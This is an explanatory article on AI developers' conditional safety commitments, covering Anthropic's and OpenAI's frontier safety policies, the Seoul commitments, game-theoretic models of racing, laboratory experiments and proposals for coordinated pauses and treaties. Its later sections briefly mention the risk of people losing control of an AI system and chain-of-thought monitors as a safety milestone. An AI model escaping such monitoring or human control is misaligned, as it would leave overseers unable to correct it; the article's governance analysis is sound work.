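# Commitments by AI developers to support multilateral action if unilateral efforts fail

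## What a conditional commitment to joint action is

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if a stated event occurs or if particular parties act in a stated way. AI developers have made such promises about safety, most of them since 2023. In some, a company says what it will do if its own precautions are not enough or if its competitors take none. It might promise to hold back if its rivals do, help another project, or support an agreement that limits all developers.

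The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They make most of their promises in frontier safety policies, which are published documents that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Very few of these policies explicitly promise multilateral action, meaning action that several developers or governments agree on together. Most contain a statement that comes close to such a promise, and it takes careful reading to tell how close.

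### One promise in five parts

An appendix to Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a useful example. Anthropic promises that if every serious competitor can make a strong case that its most powerful models are safe, Anthropic will be at least as careful as those competitors, and will hold back its own models until it is. A promise like this has five parts, though drafters often leave one or two unstated.

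The promise takes effect only when a trigger event occurs. Here the trigger is the arrival of what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team in a field where fast progress might threaten international security. One of the company's tests is whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.

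Anthropic must also have strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that they have contained the catastrophic risk. A single reckless competitor at the frontier would make this condition fail, however careful the rest may be.

Under this commitment, Anthropic would meet or exceed the competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay development and deployment for as long as that takes. The delay makes this commitment stronger than another in the same appendix. Under that one, if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do equally well, but will not necessarily delay anything.

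Anthropic itself judges, on its own best efforts, whether its competitors are careful and whether it has caught up with them, and it warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether the scenario applies. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers assess whether the company followed its procedures, not matters of substance. Weak checking is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. The median policy scored about 18 per cent on the assessors' criteria.

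Finally, Anthropic wrote no exit clause into this promise and hardly needs one, because the duty lapses as soon as a careless rival appears. The board can also amend the whole policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. It called one a comprehensive rewrite, and most of the other changes were small.

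### Why one developer's restraint may not lower the total risk

Why bring rivals into it at all? A company that thinks its next model is too dangerous could simply not build it.

Anthropic argues that society cares about the combined risk from all developers. If one pauses development to work on safety while others continue without strong protections, those others set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. This could leave the world less safe than before. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

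Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. If one developer stops altogether, the total drops to 10 per cent. The total rises only if the remaining developer's own risk climbs past 19 per cent as a result, for example because it picks up the other's customers and staff and hurries. That might happen, but it depends on how the remaining developer reacts and doesn't follow merely from there being a rival.

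Misuse is harder for a cautious developer to prevent alone. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If a rival offers an equally capable model with poor safeguards, the would-be attacker can use that one, so good safeguards elsewhere reduce the risk very little. The total risk then depends almost entirely on the weakest protections in the industry.

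There is also a case for stopping anyway. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reviewed the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They accept that the collective action problem is real, but point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that a leading developer takes the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to solve the problem. The toy arithmetic leaves that effect out. A company deciding whether its own restraint is pointless also has a commercial interest in concluding that it is.

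### If-then commitments and the Seoul promise

The simplest safety commitments don't mention rival developers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023, described their general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called them if-then commitments: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready.

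Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a tripwire capability, which the model has if it can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent, and that the person might have a college education, six months and $50,000, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

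The ideal test would have novices try to build actual weapons, which nobody can run. Developers instead use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions, and reason that a model that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one. They can also leave a buffer by acting once a model comes near the tripwire. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can both sign. The second group expects the commitment to require little more than some testing.

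In May 2024, much of the industry made a promise along these lines. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The sixteen companies that agreed to them included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, China's Zhipu.ai and two firms from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the following February.

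AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company commits to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how it will keep risks below them, and to publish a safety framework. The strongest wording is in the fourth paragraph, where the companies commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

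The trigger is a model reaching a threshold that each company sets for itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The commitment does not depend on what others do. The promised act is to refrain. For checking, the companies promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. For exit, they note that their approaches may evolve and promise to explain changes publicly.

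So the Seoul promise is a unilateral commitment, even though twenty companies have made it together. Each developer commits to its own conduct, and its obligations stay the same whether the others cheat or take care. The promise makes one small allowance for joint action between states, by saying that companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If governments ever agreed on a limit, a signatory would have some reason to adopt it.

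Follow-through has been uneven. As of December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published policy. All twelve were among the twenty Seoul signatories, so eight signatories had no published policy. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had both, although the Seoul wording covers both. Anthropic was one of those six, and according to Williams and Freund it dropped its pause commitment two months later.

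Nobody involved claimed that such promises would be enough. In the UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Karnofsky wrote that one should not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that responsible developers might keep theirs while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

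### Four things a developer can promise

A conditional commitment to joint action adds a second "if", about other people, to Karnofsky's form. The "then" can be any of four quite different acts.

A developer can promise to match its rivals' precautions, as Anthropic does in the appendix. This promise requires only the precautions that rivals already take, so it requires none in a careless industry.

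A developer can promise to assist another project. OpenAI's 2018 Charter committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any suitably careful project that came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did. On paper, this is the most demanding of the four promises, since the developer agrees to stop competing.

A developer can promise to join a shared limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs that binds every participant. Someone has to draw up the limit first. In 2026, some leaders of AI companies called for pacing, their word for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Pacing a whole industry would require such a limit.

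A company can also promise to advocate regulation or a treaty. It can do this alone, immediately, and without spending much. Outsiders have trouble judging how well it kept the promise, because a company that made three phone calls and one that spent half its lobbying budget can both say they advocated.

### Matching clauses and release clauses

A matching clause is a developer's promise to be as careful as its rivals are, or to restrain itself if they do. A release clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not keep similar ones. Both tie a company's precautions to its competitors', so someone skimming two policies could easily confuse them.

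The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous capability if another developer released a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

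A company with a release clause starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them, while one with a matching clause starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as a move from a release clause to a matching clause. In their account, the company would loosen a high standard under the old policy if competitors lagged, whereas under the new one it adopts stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

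This would hardly matter if developers had perfect information, because both clauses would lead to strong safeguards when rivals were careful and allow weak ones when they weren't. The clauses differ in effect when a developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

| What the developer knows about its rivals | Under a matching clause | Under a release clause |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that they are careful | Must raise its safeguards | Must keep its strong safeguards |
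| Strong evidence that they are careless | May stay at the lower level | May lower its safeguards |
| No clear evidence either way | May stay at the lower level | Must keep its strong safeguards |

The bottom row is the most worrying because Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information. When a developer is unsure about its rivals, a release clause favours caution and a matching clause favours carrying on.

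Release clauses may work less well in practice than this suggests. A company under heavy commercial pressure, bound by a strict promise with an exception, has a strong incentive to conclude that the exception applies. Williams and Freund make roughly this point in defence of the rewrite: had Anthropic kept its pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a modest promise that a company keeps. Whether they are right depends on how modest the promise is and whether rivals ever provide the evidence that would lead the company to promise more.

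### Supporting an agreement and being bound by one

A release clause can also include a promise of joint action. METR drafted sample wording, which Karnofsky reproduces in a note to his Carnegie Endowment primer. Under this wording, a developer might continue development after all if it believes others are moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and it has exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. Meanwhile, it would work with states or other authorities on immediate limits "that would affect all AI developers (including us)", and tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

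This is about the closest the drafting comes to a promise of multilateral action once unilateral efforts have failed. However, it is a template, and even a company that adopted it word for word would be promising to seek limits on everyone while it continued development, without committing to stop when a particular limit was proposed. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly paired continued development with a promise to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

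A company can promise to support an agreement without promising to be bound by it. A company that supports an agreement lobbies, testifies and publishes proposals, but remains free to object to the text that negotiators produce. A company that agrees to be bound has to name the limit or the body that will set it, and give up the right to withdraw when the limit starts to harm its interests. In its current policy, Anthropic promises support. It recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is adequate, and says that it will push for this through policy advocacy. It also writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

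Companies cannot sign treaties, and laws bind them whether or not they supported them. A promise to be bound therefore matters most in agreements among developers, where no law yet applies. The value of a promise to support multilateral action depends on how much the company does to fulfill it. Williams and Freund judged in 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to win stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied.

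## Why a developer would make its restraint depend on others

A developer can lose more than it gains by holding back alone, even though it and its rivals may all be better off if they hold back together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has simple models of this situation. The payoffs in the examples below are invented numbers that represent everything a developer cares about, including its profits and its own exposure to catastrophe. Higher numbers are better.

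### Two developers and a binding promise

Suppose two developers can each race or hold back. If both race, each gets a payoff of 2. If both hold back, each gets 3, since the danger falls and neither loses ground to the other. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Two developers choosing between racing and restraint face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A developer's payoff from racing is 4 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival races, compared with 3 and 1 from restraint. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint.

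Now suppose each developer's only alternative to racing is a binding promise to restrain itself if the other does. If both promise, both restrain themselves and get 3. If only one promises, the condition fails, so both race and each gets 2. A developer that refuses always gets 2, so promising never leaves it worse off and leaves it better off if the other developer also promises.

This holds only while there are no other options. Against a rival that would restrain itself unconditionally, racing earns 4 and the promise earns 3. But the rival has little reason to do so, because the conditional promise would earn it just as much against a cautious developer and more against a racing one. An unconditional pause makes sense mainly for a company that hopes to influence others by example, as Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic might.

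The promise must also be binding, because if it is only an announcement, each developer does best to make it, wait for the other to hold back, and then race ahead.

### When developers need only assurance

Suppose instead that a lone racer gets 2.5 rather than 4, perhaps because it believes that racing might cause a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, itself included. A developer now does best to restrain itself if its rival does, since 3 beats 2.5, but it still does best to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them could catch a hare alone.

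In a stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability p, restraint earns 1 + 2p on average and racing earns 2 + 0.5p, so restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. Two developers that would both prefer mutual restraint might race anyway because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. A conditional promise removes this doubt, and it needs little enforcement, because neither developer gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

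Researchers disagree about which game AI developers and their governments are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing towards human-level AI assume the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It disputes those payoffs, arguing that racing raises various risks and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, cites earlier writers who see the race as a "trust dilemma", in which mutual restraint is the only sound choice for rational states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, developers might need only assurance that others will join them to adopt a safety practice, but enforcement to slow down.

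Whether a developer gains from making its restraint conditional on others' depends largely on how dangerous the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) use a simple race between two companies. It lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that has made more progress wins a prize of 100. Unsafe development pays more in every round, but a company that relies on it may lose everything at the end. Two companies that always develop safely can expect 59 each, while two that never do can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of keeping their winnings. Mutual caution is therefore better for both once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that, two companies that care only about their own winnings do better if both race, so they gain nothing from a conditional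 promise.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a richer model. Two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research and institutions, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

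If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. If the danger is high, only pacing is. The firms in this model can pace without any contract or regulator, and they do so only to protect their profits. Both firms in the model know how large the danger is, but real developers don't. A company that puts the risk at 1 per cent may see a prisoner's dilemma where a rival that puts it at 20 per cent sees a stag hunt.

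### Cheating that nobody notices

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose a developer can promise restraint and then secretly race. With probability q, the rival never notices and the cheating developer gets 4. Otherwise, the rival finds out at once and races too, and the cheating developer gets 2. Cheating yields 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q on average, while honesty yields 3, so the bargain holds only if q is below one half.

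The limit of one half on q depends on how much a secret lead is worth. If it were worth 10 rather than 4, the expected payoff from cheating would be 2 + 8q, and q would have to be below one eighth. Mistaken accusations also lower the limit. If a rival wrongly accuses an honest developer one time in five and goes back to racing, the expected payoff from honesty is only 2.8, and q must be below 0.4 even if a secret lead is worth only 4.

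How quickly a breach is detected also matters, whatever the means of detection. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The firm may already have benefited from a breach by the time it is discovered.

### Five developers and the temptation to stay out

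With more than two developers, some can restrain themselves while others enjoy the benefit. Suppose there are five. Each one that restrains itself gives up something it values at 1, and its restraint is worth 0.4 to every developer, including itself. This leaves that developer 0.6 worse off, though the five together are better off by 1.

| Developers that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets | All five together get |
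|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | – | 5 |

A group needs at least three members for them to do better than if everyone raced. Even then, the two outsiders get 1.2 each, compared with 0.2 for each member, because they free-ride, benefiting from the members' restraint without holding back themselves.

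A minimum participation clause means that an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or share of parties has joined. Suppose the developers set the minimum at three, and exactly three join. None of them wants to leave, because the agreement would lapse and its payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. Neither outsider wants to join, because its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The agreement is stable, but every developer would rather be an outsider, so they could all wait a long time for three others to sign.

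If the developers set the minimum at five, nobody can free-ride. A developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 1, so all five have a reason to join, and together they get 5 rather than 3. However, a single holdout now blocks the whole agreement. Suppose one developer thinks the danger is exaggerated and values each company's restraint at 0.1 instead of 0.4. It would lose 0.5 by joining, so it refuses, and the other four also get 0.

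Would those four really give up, when they could go ahead without the holdout and get 0.6 each? The economist Scott Barrett built his account of treaties around this kind of question in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He studied agreements between states, which no higher authority can enforce, using payoffs of the same form as those in the table. He argued that an agreement can enforce itself only if members face a threat that keeps them in, and the remaining members would, as a group, want to carry out that threat.

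The agreement among the five developers fails this test. If one leaves, the other four do better to continue than to dissolve the agreement. The leaver can foresee this, and it gets 1.6 instead of 1. If one leaves a group of four, the remaining three also continue, because they still gain 0.2 each by doing so. The threat to dissolve the agreement is believable only in a group of three, where the two left behind would lose 0.2 each by continuing and so would stop. A minimum of five works only if the developers can somehow commit themselves not to strike a new deal once one of them has refused.

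Barrett concluded that the more there is to gain from full cooperation, the fewer parties can sustain it. Suppose each developer's restraint were worth 0.9 to everyone. Full restraint would then give each developer 3.5, but the agreement would have only two members, because two already gain 0.8 each without the rest. If restraint were worth 0.21, all five would stay in, because the remaining four would lose 0.16 each if one left, but full restraint would give each developer only 0.05. His earlier *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reached a similarly pessimistic result for resources that many countries share.

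The conclusion assumes that each developer that holds back adds the same benefit. That isn't true of misuse, where the risk depends largely on the developer with the weakest protections. Four careful developers would have no reason to keep holding back if a careless fifth didn't, so their threat to dissolve the agreement would be believable. But the fifth could also end the agreement by refusing to take part, and if it didn't care about misuse, the threat wouldn't change its decision.

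Barrett also thought that cheating was a smaller problem than leaving. A member that cheats can do no worse than it would by leaving, so a penalty that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating, provided the others notice the cheating. He applied his theory only to states and warned against extending it to companies, which can sign contracts that courts will enforce where the law lets them cooperate, and may be unable to negotiate openly where it doesn't.

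### When everyone promises to act second

A conditional promise can fail even when everyone is sincere. Suppose each of five developers says it will hold back once the other four have. All five would be content if everyone held back, but each waits for the others, so none of them holds back. Anthropic's matching clause has this weakness. If every frontier developer adopted only that clause, and all of them started out careless, each would wait for evidence of the others' caution before becoming cautious itself.

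The developers in this example would all keep their promises whether everyone holds back or no one does. The solution is to collect the promises first, work out the largest group that could hold back without violating anyone's condition, and have all its members start at the same moment, so that none has to go first and risk acting alone.

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), the economist Andreas Reischmann designed a procedure in which each participant states how many others must contribute before it will. Suppose four of five developers require 1, 2, 2 and 4 others, and the fifth refuses outright. A group of five is impossible because of the refusal, and a group of four fails because the developer that requires four others would have only three. A group of three works because each member requires at most two others. Those three restrain themselves, and the other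 two are free to race.

Developers can make their restraint depend on too many others. If three developers will each hold back only if three others do, and the only two other developers refuse, nobody holds back, although the three would have gained by doing so together. A minimum participation clause is a simple form of this condition in which every signatory accepts the same required number of participants.

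The procedure doesn't eliminate free-riding either. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, uses the same numbers as the table above, with five participants and a benefit of 0.4. Three contribute, each on condition that two others do, and two refuse. No participant can gain by changing only its own answer. The two free-riders would also reject a deal in which all five contribute, since they would get 1 each instead of 1.2.

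### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Reischmann tested the procedure at Heidelberg University on 195 people, most of them students. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and either kept them or put them into a group project, and each contribution gave all five members 6 points. In some groups, players could only choose whether to contribute. In the others, they could make conditional offers, and a computer carried out the largest workable set of offers.

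Groups with and without conditional offers started at similar levels, but contributions without them then declined, as they usually do in such games. Reischmann reports that over the last ten rounds players contributed 93 per cent of the time with conditional offers and 60 per cent without them. In a harder version, each player had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project. Players knew whether they stood to gain, but not whether the others did, and those who would gain nothing almost always kept their points. Among those who did stand to gain, the rates were 81 and 53 per cent. Cooperation in this version collapsed in the final rounds, partly because some groups had not settled on a stable arrangement and more than one defection was usually enough to end a group's cooperation. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann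 and Oechssler, 2018), the published article, also concludes that conditional offers significantly increased contributions.

These groups had an easier task than the five developers. Each member got back 6 points for every 10 contributed, so two free-riders in a group with three contributors would get 28 points each, and they would get 30 if all five contributed. Each could therefore safely offer to join if everyone else did. At the benefit of 0.4 used above, the same free-riders would drop from 22 points to 20 by joining, so they would stay out. The high contribution rates in Heidelberg partly reflect the project's high return.

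Negotiators must also decide what to promise. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three types of commitment in a Munich laboratory with 500 participants. Groups of four negotiated over payments into a shared project, and in the main versions members differed in wealth and in how much they stood to gain. Some groups made individual commitments, with each person deciding only their own payment. Others negotiated a list of payments, one for each member, which took effect only if everyone who had joined the talks agreed. The rest negotiated a single minimum payment for all participants, and the lowest proposal became binding on everyone.

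When the rules enforced the agreements, groups that used the single minimum invested 83 per cent of the ideal amount, compared with 45 per cent with individual commitments and 48 per cent with a full list. A player who raised the lowest proposal raised everyone's payment along with their own, and no one had to pay more than they had proposed. Schmidt and Ockenfels sum this up as "I will if you will". Only 43 per cent of negotiations over a full list succeeded. In a version where all four members were alike, the full list (58 per cent) did about as well as the single minimum (57 per cent), presumably because equal payments were then the obvious deal.

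The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so they look most like the individual design, which did poorly. A common standard would be closer to the single minimum, but if the lowest proposal binds everyone, one unwilling participant can pull the standard down to almost nothing. For climate policy, Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore suggest starting with a club of major players and bringing in the others later with rewards and penalties.

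*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested in a laboratory experiment whether a leader's conditional promise would make three followers contribute more. The promise could help when it was credible and when carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers' welfare. Both effects were significant only if the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. This could be a problem for a leading AI company, since rivals may suspect that a general slowdown would mostly protect its lead.

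### From students to AI companies

These experiments are good evidence that the way a conditional promise works can cause otherwise similar people to cooperate much more or much less. The researchers changed little besides the form of the promise, and behaviour changed with it in two laboratories that used rather different rules.

The experiments in Munich and Heidelberg provide little evidence of how large the effect would be among AI developers. Participants earned about €20 on average in Munich and less than €12 in Heidelberg, while a developer that slows down might forgo billions. Schmidt and Ockenfels caution that a new negotiating style won't automatically produce more cooperation outside the laboratory, and that the number of parties might change the result.

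Companies may also have different motives from the players. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes a classic experiment in which about half of the subjects gave more when others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did. A company's board answers to investors and may behave more like the free-riding third. On the other hand, the Munich players negotiated anonymously through a computer, according to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, whereas AI executives know one another and have public reputations to lose. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

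The players in both laboratory experiments also knew the rules and what their choices could earn them, and they never faced an unknown threshold beyond which everyone would lose. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about how dangerous their models are and can hide what they are building.

The biggest gap is in enforcement, because the software in Heidelberg carried out every promise and companies have no equivalent. The closest comparison for a developer's voluntary pledge is a version of the Munich experiment in which players could break their agreements at no cost. The single minimum still did best there, but groups that used it invested 52 per cent of the ideal after promising 78 per cent. Investments under each of the other designs were 34 per cent of the ideal.

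## Deciding that acting alone has failed

A developer that promises joint action if its own efforts fail needs a way to tell when they have failed. It has to judge from test results, its own security and whatever it can see of its competitors, and it may profit from judging wrongly.

### Three possible triggers

A model may cross a danger threshold, for example by being able to coach a novice through building a biological weapon. The developer's own staff usually judge this from test results, sometimes with outside evaluators. Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model is a threshold of this kind. Crossing one is a reason for joint action mainly because competitors are probably close to building something similar. It doesn't show that acting alone has failed, since the developer may have good safeguards ready.

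A developer's own safeguards may also fall short of what it thinks its next model needs. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast dataset, is the longest and most expensive stage of building it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety than it had so far reached. Anthropic set that standard itself and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. A shortfall like this calls for joint action only if the developer concludes that it can't fix the problem alone, or can't stop for long enough while others continue.

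Acting alone can also fail when a developer has good safeguards but a rival's poor ones leave society exposed. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Evidence for this trigger is the hardest to get because most of it is inside other companies. Anyone can test a model that a rival sells, but not one that the rival uses only internally. The developer judging its rivals also competes with them, and a release clause would give it a reason to find them careless.

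Amodei wants Congress to take some of these decisions away from developers. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. The proposal would cover every American developer, but not a careless developer abroad.

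### Pausing together after a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that all AI companies should stop work if one of them makes a dangerous discovery. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and 93 per cent agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous ones, though it was less clear what other developers should do in that case.

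Their scheme has five steps. First, developers or outside bodies test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people or finding security flaws in software. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't deploy it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and publishes no related research. Developers can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so participants could not openly release their frontier models.

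The third step is to tell the other developers, who then pause their own similar models under the same restrictions. The company that made the discovery could contact them directly, announce it publicly, or have a third party pass on the warning. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only once the models reach certain safety thresholds.

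A developer that reports a danger can keep much of its lead, because its rivals stop too. But a developer can still avoid a pause by not running the tests. Alaga and Schuett expect some to do this, because tests take time and companies want to release models quickly. They suggest whistleblower programmes, or a third party with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

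Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides and what makes the others stop:

| Version | Who finds that a model has failed | Why other developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, or an evaluator it chooses | Public pressure |
| Agreement among developers | Whoever the agreement names | They agreed to pause under stated conditions |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests several developers' models | They agreed to pause if any model fails |
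| Legal requirement | Whoever the law names | The law requires it |

The shared auditor looks like the most useful version short of a law, although it could do nothing about developers that never hired it. It would apply the same tests to all its clients, and they would not have to take a competitor's word for a finding that stops their work. It might also ease the antitrust problem, which Alaga and Schuett consider a major obstacle to any joint pause.

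All four versions depend on how dangerous a model has to be to fail and which models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both definitions open. A low bar for danger would bring frequent and expensive pauses, while a high one might let a dangerous model through. To judge similarity, developers could compare size, architecture, training data or computing power, but they keep many of these details secret, and a company that wants to continue will say that its model is different.

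### A treaty that lets governments order a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the decision to governments. Any developer that exceeded a set threshold of computing power would come under strict oversight, with audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to study and test advanced AI, would oversee the audits. The institutes could order a pause if they decided that the risks, including the risk of people losing control of an AI system, had become unacceptable.

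Computing power is fairly easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Deciding when a risk is unacceptable is much harder. The Observatory mentions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose goal for new reactors is core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate how often core damage would occur from long records of how pumps and valves fail. There are no such records for loss of control over AI, so the institutes would have to rely on test results and expert opinion.

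The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the Observatory thinks it could work only if the United States and China joined. Institutes that answer to rival governments would then have to agree about a danger, even when a pause would hurt one country far more than the other. A developer can't bring such a treaty into force, but it could promise to open its models to the institutes before one exists, and to stop if they advised it to.

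### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits among themselves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he called for an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and states what developers must achieve before they go past it. Further limits would follow in the same way. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

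Pachocki is worried that AI will soon speed up its own development. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and after one upgrade they began solving long-standing ones in quick succession. He thinks pretraining research could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep pace.

Most of the terms of Pachocki's proposal are still missing. He didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also didn't settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay,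 and eight days later he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. The essay does not commit OpenAI to stopping at any particular point, with or without its rivals.

### What perplexity measures

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has N tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, where n = N. Then:

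log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.15. Roughly, the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice between 2.15 tokens. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, so its log-perplexity would be 0 and its perplexity 1. Perplexity can't be lower than 1 because no probability is greater than 1.

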